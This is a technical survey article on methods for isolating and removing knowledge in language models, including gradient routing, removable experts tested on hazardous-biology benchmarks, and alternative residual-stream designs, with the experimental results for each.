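With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

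The likely reason is that the separation reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish from labelled text, the model relies mostly on them to predict unlabelled Spanish too, so they also receive most of the updates. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by turning off all masking in a trained model and measuring the gradients. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than in the others, even though both sets of weights shared a residual stream and the unlabelled text contained no indication of where to store it.

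SGTM is worse than filtering at keeping English, and a filter that caught every Spanish story would match SGTM at removing Spanish. Even in the Wikipedia test, where the labels came from a real classifier, filtering already removed most of the biology. SGTM's advantage would matter most if a large model could learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that a filter had missed.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny. The Spanish text also had many words that the English stories never used, which must have made the two languages easier to separate. The models were too small to score meaningfully on tests such as WMDP, so all these results measure prediction loss, not dangerous abilities. Neither SGTM nor filtering stops a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

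### Larger models and several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), places a small extra MLP for each subject beside every ordinary MLP block, called the core. The outputs add up:

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

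Here E₁ and E₂ are the extra MLPs, and m₁ and m₂ are 1 when the corresponding MLP is on and 0 when it is off. Virology text runs through the core and the virology module, always updating the module but only sometimes updating the core. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the module for one subject switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained without text on it, and it performed nearly the same as an ordinary model on general text. This worked even though half of the specialist batches also updated the core. The modules presumably learned most of the specialist material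 first and left the core little to learn, much as the reserved weights did in SGTM.

One training run can therefore provide a model for every combination of subjects. Filtering would need 2ᴺ separate models for N subjects, or 16 for these four, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. The same post says the reserved part must be large enough, or the model will store some of the knowledge elsewhere. Masks of 1% and 2% failed in LACUNA, which shows that there is a minimum size, at least for memorizing personal details.

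As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject widened, and GRAM's performance stayed close to that of the filtered models. This is much better evidence about scale than SGTM offered. The test of durability was weaker because Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens of the removed subject. They expect some recovery with much more data, even from filtered models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

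Gradient routing can also apply to behaviour a model learns by trial and error. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a version for models of up to 8 billion parameters. It adds two sets of weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour during training, only the discardable set learns from that example, and its update is doubled to make up for the one the other set misses.

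### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM have to be used from the start of training, so they can't be applied to an existing model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge after training, in mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts add their outputs to the same residual stream.

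Their method, REX, finds the eight experts in each layer that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. It adds copies of them as new experts and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text then changes only the new experts and the router, which learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. Training on general text changes the original experts, with the new ones switched off. Finally, the developers remove the new experts and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

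| Accuracy on WMDP biology | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After REX, new experts attached | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| After REX, new experts removed | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after more training | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, after more training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The second and third rows come from models that are identical except for the new experts. In Qwen3.5, those experts account for 48 points of accuracy on hazardous biology and only about 3 points on MMLU. MMLU scores fell by 4 to 6 points compared with the original models, mostly in biology and health subjects, so the side effects were concentrated near the target, as with SGTM.

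Removing the new experts was not enough by itself. In Intern-S2, it lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and cleanup with RMU then lowered it to 29.6%, a larger drop. Jin and colleagues think the remaining knowledge was in the original experts and in parts that the relocation never trains, such as attention. Removing eight of the original experts from each layer instead left accuracy at about 79%, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge.

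The extra training used 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material left out. REX's models kept their hazardous experts during this training. The researchers then removed those experts, along with anything they had relearned, which gave REX an advantage over RMU. This is a fair test for a company that wants to keep training its own model before release. But someone who downloads the released model won't have those experts, so any hazardous knowledge the model relearns will go into the remaining weights, and the scores don't measure how fast that would happen.

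## Unrolling or dividing the stream

The experiments with known weights all kept the ordinary residual stream. One can find out what the stream contributes by calculating every connection that runs through it, or by training models with a different design in its place. Researchers have done both, though apparently not yet to test editing or unlearning.

### Every connection written out

If one unit writes to the stream in direction a and another reads from it in direction b, the virtual weight connecting them is the dot product a · b. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) calculates all of these weights for a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream. The researchers left out normalization so that the products would be exact, and re-expressed the MLP block's 1,024 neurons as 4,096 features that are easier to interpret.

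The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million possible connections from a current token to a next one. It produces all of them from two matrices with about 2.1 million weights in total. One matrix has a writing vector for each token, and the other has a reading vector for each token. Over all paths through the model, 2.9 million parameters unroll into about 331 million connections.

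This economy means that the connections can't all vary independently. Changing what the token "IN" writes affects its connections to all 4,096 outputs, and changing how the model reads an output affects that output's connections to everything else. The first section's three directions, set 120 degrees apart, show the problem on a small scale. Each connects to itself with weight 1 and to the other two with weight −1/2. Setting one of the −1/2 weights to zero without changing the other weights would require a third dimension. Turner and colleagues point out that no edit to the original parameters is equivalent to removing a single virtual weight.

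### "IN" and "utions"

In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN". The score for each possible token is the sum of the scores from three paths: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP block. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). The model still predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly.

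The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. If training could have set each connection separately, nothing in the data would have made this one large.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to find such connections. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the connection, and helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. A harmful connection has negative helpfulness. For connections that lead straight to the output,

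effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where w is the virtual weight, s is the activity of the source and p is the probability of the target token. If p is 30%, the last factor is 0.21, and if p is 0.01%, it is about 0.0001. A connection to the likelier token is therefore some 2,100 times as effective as an equally strong connection to the other. This is why "utions" does little damage. The other paths give it such a low score that its connection from "IN" is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest ones from the same token.

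### Common but weak interference

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. A rise of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, just under half were helpful on average, and the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. The most effective connections were nearly always helpful.

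So a trained transformer does contain interference, but training seems to keep it weak where it would affect ordinary text. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmless because the rest of the model outweighs it. But an edit adds a vector that the model wasn't trained to balance, so a connection that used to make no difference could start to affect the output.

Private connections would require many more weights. The 15% that remain after the heavier pruning amount to about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number, the model became much worse. They suspect that a better choice of features would need fewer connections. A model trained with private connections from the start might also need fewer, so the 17-fold increase is a rough estimate.

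This model has only one MLP block, so the study can't show how interference builds up from layer to layer. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections. The example still supports the width explanation, because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions however many layers add to the same sum.

### One stream for attention, one for MLP blocks

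Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream according to which kind of block writes to it:

token stream: t(l+1) = t(l) + attention output

context stream: c(l+1) = c(l) + MLP output

The token stream starts with the input token's vector, and the context stream starts at zero. MLP blocks read the sum of the two. Attention blocks also use the sum to compute attention weights, but they copy content only from the token stream.

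Kerce and Fox report costs of 2.5% to 8%, but these are the costs of a second restriction, which limits how the channels of different attention heads mix. The baseline for those figures already had two streams. A separate comparison gives the cost of the split itself:

| Restriction | Loss without it | Loss with it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two streams instead of one | 2.58 | 2.67 | 3.5% |
| Heads exchange content only through one number per pair | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
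| Heads fully separate in attention | 2.42 | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Heads fully separate in attention and MLP blocks | 2.42 | 2.62 | 8% |

The models had about 29 million parameters and were trained on school materials, so the drawbacks could be quite different for a large model trained on varied text.

The two streams carry different information. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. But the streams are split by type of block, not by subject, so facts about France and facts about Germany still share both streams. Each MLP block also still reads what earlier ones wrote.

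The split could matter more for how facts reach later tokens. In GPT-2 XL, attention apparently copies properties that MLP blocks wrote at the subject, but in the Dual-Stream Transformer it can't copy anything an MLP block wrote. An edit like ROME's, made at the subject, could affect later tokens only by changing the attention pattern. The model would presumably have to recall facts in some other way, and nobody seems to have checked how.

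The last row of the table describes something closer to private channels. With six heads, the model's 516 dimensions form six channels of 86, and each channel has its own small MLP. Until the output layer combines the channels, content in one can affect another only by changing the attention weights. Some evidence suggests that separating the heads encourages specialization. In a version that separated the heads only in attention, one head picked out the right antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25 to 30% for heads in the unrestricted version. But that head specialized in a function, and someone editing the model would want channels that specialize in particular facts.

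A follow-up paper, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026), combines two streams with a training signal at every layer, because self-repair had hidden the effect of removing important heads. AI-Radar, an Italian technology site, reports that ablations had 5 to 23 times as much effect in models with this signal as in models trained in the standard way. If so, much of the gain came from how the models were trained.

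### Several streams side by side

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several, usually four, each as wide as the original. The update rule for a block f is

X(l+1) = M X(l) + wᵀ f(r X(l))

X has one row for each stream. The read weights r combine the streams into one vector for the block, the write weights w set how much of the block's output goes to each stream, and the matrix M mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three from the current contents of the streams.

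Suppose two streams hold one number each, 4 and 0. If M exchanges a quarter of their contents, they become 3 and 1. With read weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the block receives 2. If it outputs 6 and the write weights are 1 and 0, the streams end up at 9 and 1.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open-weight models, training often became unstable when M was unconstrained. DeepSeek therefore requires M to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Mixing can then move content between streams but can't amplify it.

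In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams. They removed two streams at a layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this undid. The average over layers ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the pair. When streams 0 and 1 were removed, restoring stream 0 recovered 84% and restoring stream 1 recovered 59%. They found no pair in which both streams were necessary for a good recovery, and concluded that some streams are largely redundant.

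Two streams can show high recovery without holding the same information. Peng and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change. If two streams each supplied half of a signal, restoring one would halve what was missing and cut the divergence to a quarter, a 75% recovery even though neither stream duplicated the other. The rule is only approximate for larger damage, but it makes these figures weak evidence of redundancy. The figures are also no evidence that the streams are modules, because they don't show whether changing one stream leaves the knowledge in the others intact, which an editor would need to know.

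### Why more streams need not mean more modules

Each block still receives a single vector, the weighted sum of the streams. A stream is hidden from a block only if the block's read weight for it is close to zero, and ordinary training doesn't reward that. The streams also start as identical copies and are trained on the same objective, so nothing assigns them different subjects.

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that one stream can dominate in small models. They examined models of 120 and 360 million parameters. In the smaller one, a single stream supplied most of what the blocks read and received most of what they wrote. From the fifth layer on, it also held most of the interpretable features the researchers could identify. A small early advantage probably reinforces itself, because a stream that receives more updates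 grows longer and so contributes more to later reads. The imbalance appeared with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams, but was milder with more streams. Giving each stream a slightly different, learned scaling at the start reduced the imbalance and improved the model's predictions.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters, used its streams more evenly. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a typical block effectively used about two of the four streams. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source for most blocks in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 for most blocks in the second half. Beyond the first layer, the cosine similarity between streams averaged 0.40, so they were far from identical.

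But the streams seem to divide the work by depth rather than by subject. At a given block, close to 90% of the tokens in a text had the same dominant stream. If the streams served as modules for different subjects, the dominant stream should change as the subject changes. The streams hardly mixed in the second half of the network, and replacing M with no mixing there raised perplexity by only 1.9%, compared with 41% in the first half. Even without mixing, information can pass from one stream to another through any block that reads the first and writes to the second.

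Training can make streams specialize. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained search models that match documents to queries both by exact words and by meaning. In one version, both objectives used all four streams, and the streams stayed nearly identical. In the other, each objective had two streams of its own at the output. Similarity between the two pairs fell to about 0.26, while similarity within each pair stayed at 0.99. The architecture and data were otherwise the same.

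The two versions were much alike until the last few layers, where they separated. This fits the results from SGTM and GRAM, where training pressure caused the separation. Extra streams can hold different content, but in this experiment they stayed redundant until the objectives differed. The experiment also separated only two objectives, which is far from separating thousands of facts.

### Keeping each layer's output separate

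Attention Residuals change the addition itself. The model stores each earlier layer's output, and a later layer computes its own weighted average of them. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule as

input to layer l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α₍l−1₎v₍l−1₎

where v₀ is the token's original vector, the other v's are the layers' outputs, and the weights α add up to 1. Each layer has a learned query vector and gives more weight to outputs that match it. An ordinary stream gives every output a weight of 1.

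This is closer to a message bus, because each contribution stays separate. A later layer can ignore an earlier output by giving it a weight near zero, so no block has to cancel it by writing its negative. But the weight applies to the whole output, so a layer can't use the part about France and ignore the part about Germany. An edit that writes a very long vector could also dominate the average. The model rescales outputs before computing the weights, so the vector's length doesn't increase its weight, but the vector enters the average at full length.

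Storing every output takes a lot of memory, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, so large models tend to compromise. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that adds up the outputs within each group of four transformer blocks and keeps only the group totals separate. Within a group, contributions merge as they do in an ordinary stream.

### The missing comparison

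No one seems to have published an experiment that edits or unlearns the same knowledge in matched models with different stream designs, such as Attention Residuals. Existing comparisons across architectures vary other things. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found that ROME edits worked about as well in Mamba as in a transformer of similar size, but both models have a residual stream. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen models rely more on early attention blocks to recall facts than other families do, but does not establish why. For unlearning, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found the same weaknesses in several kinds of image model and attributes them to the unlearning methods. The two alternative designs it added, ConvNeXt and Swin, both use residual connections.

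Another experiment kept the ordinary stream and changed the editing method. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) set up a small transformer that stores 16,000 facts about which author wrote which book, each in 16 wordings. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) edited up to 10% of such facts by building a new MLP block with the corrected facts and swapping it in. The overall edit score stayed above 0.98, while the best local editing method scored 0.847 when 10% of the facts were edited. A shared stream evidently allows clean edits when one replaceable block holds all the facts and the editor has a full list of them, but an ordinary language model meets neither condition.

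The available multi-stream models are poorly suited to a matched test. Peng and colleagues' model could complete only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts from CounterFact, which leaves very few facts to edit. DeepSeek's models have learned far more facts, but they have no single-stream counterpart trained on the same data. An option requiring less compute would be to adapt the method of Agarwal and colleagues, who converted an existing model to several streams without initially changing its outputs. One could train the original and converted models further on the same new facts, then edit or unlearn those facts in both.

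Such a test would also have to control for width. Four full-width streams hold four times as many numbers as one, so if the converted model had fewer side effects, the extra width might be the reason, not the division. *GHC* (2026) describes a simpler variant without mixing, which several recent models use. It performs about as well as the constrained version. Comparing four narrow streams of this kind with one stream of the same total width would come closer to isolating the effect of sharing.
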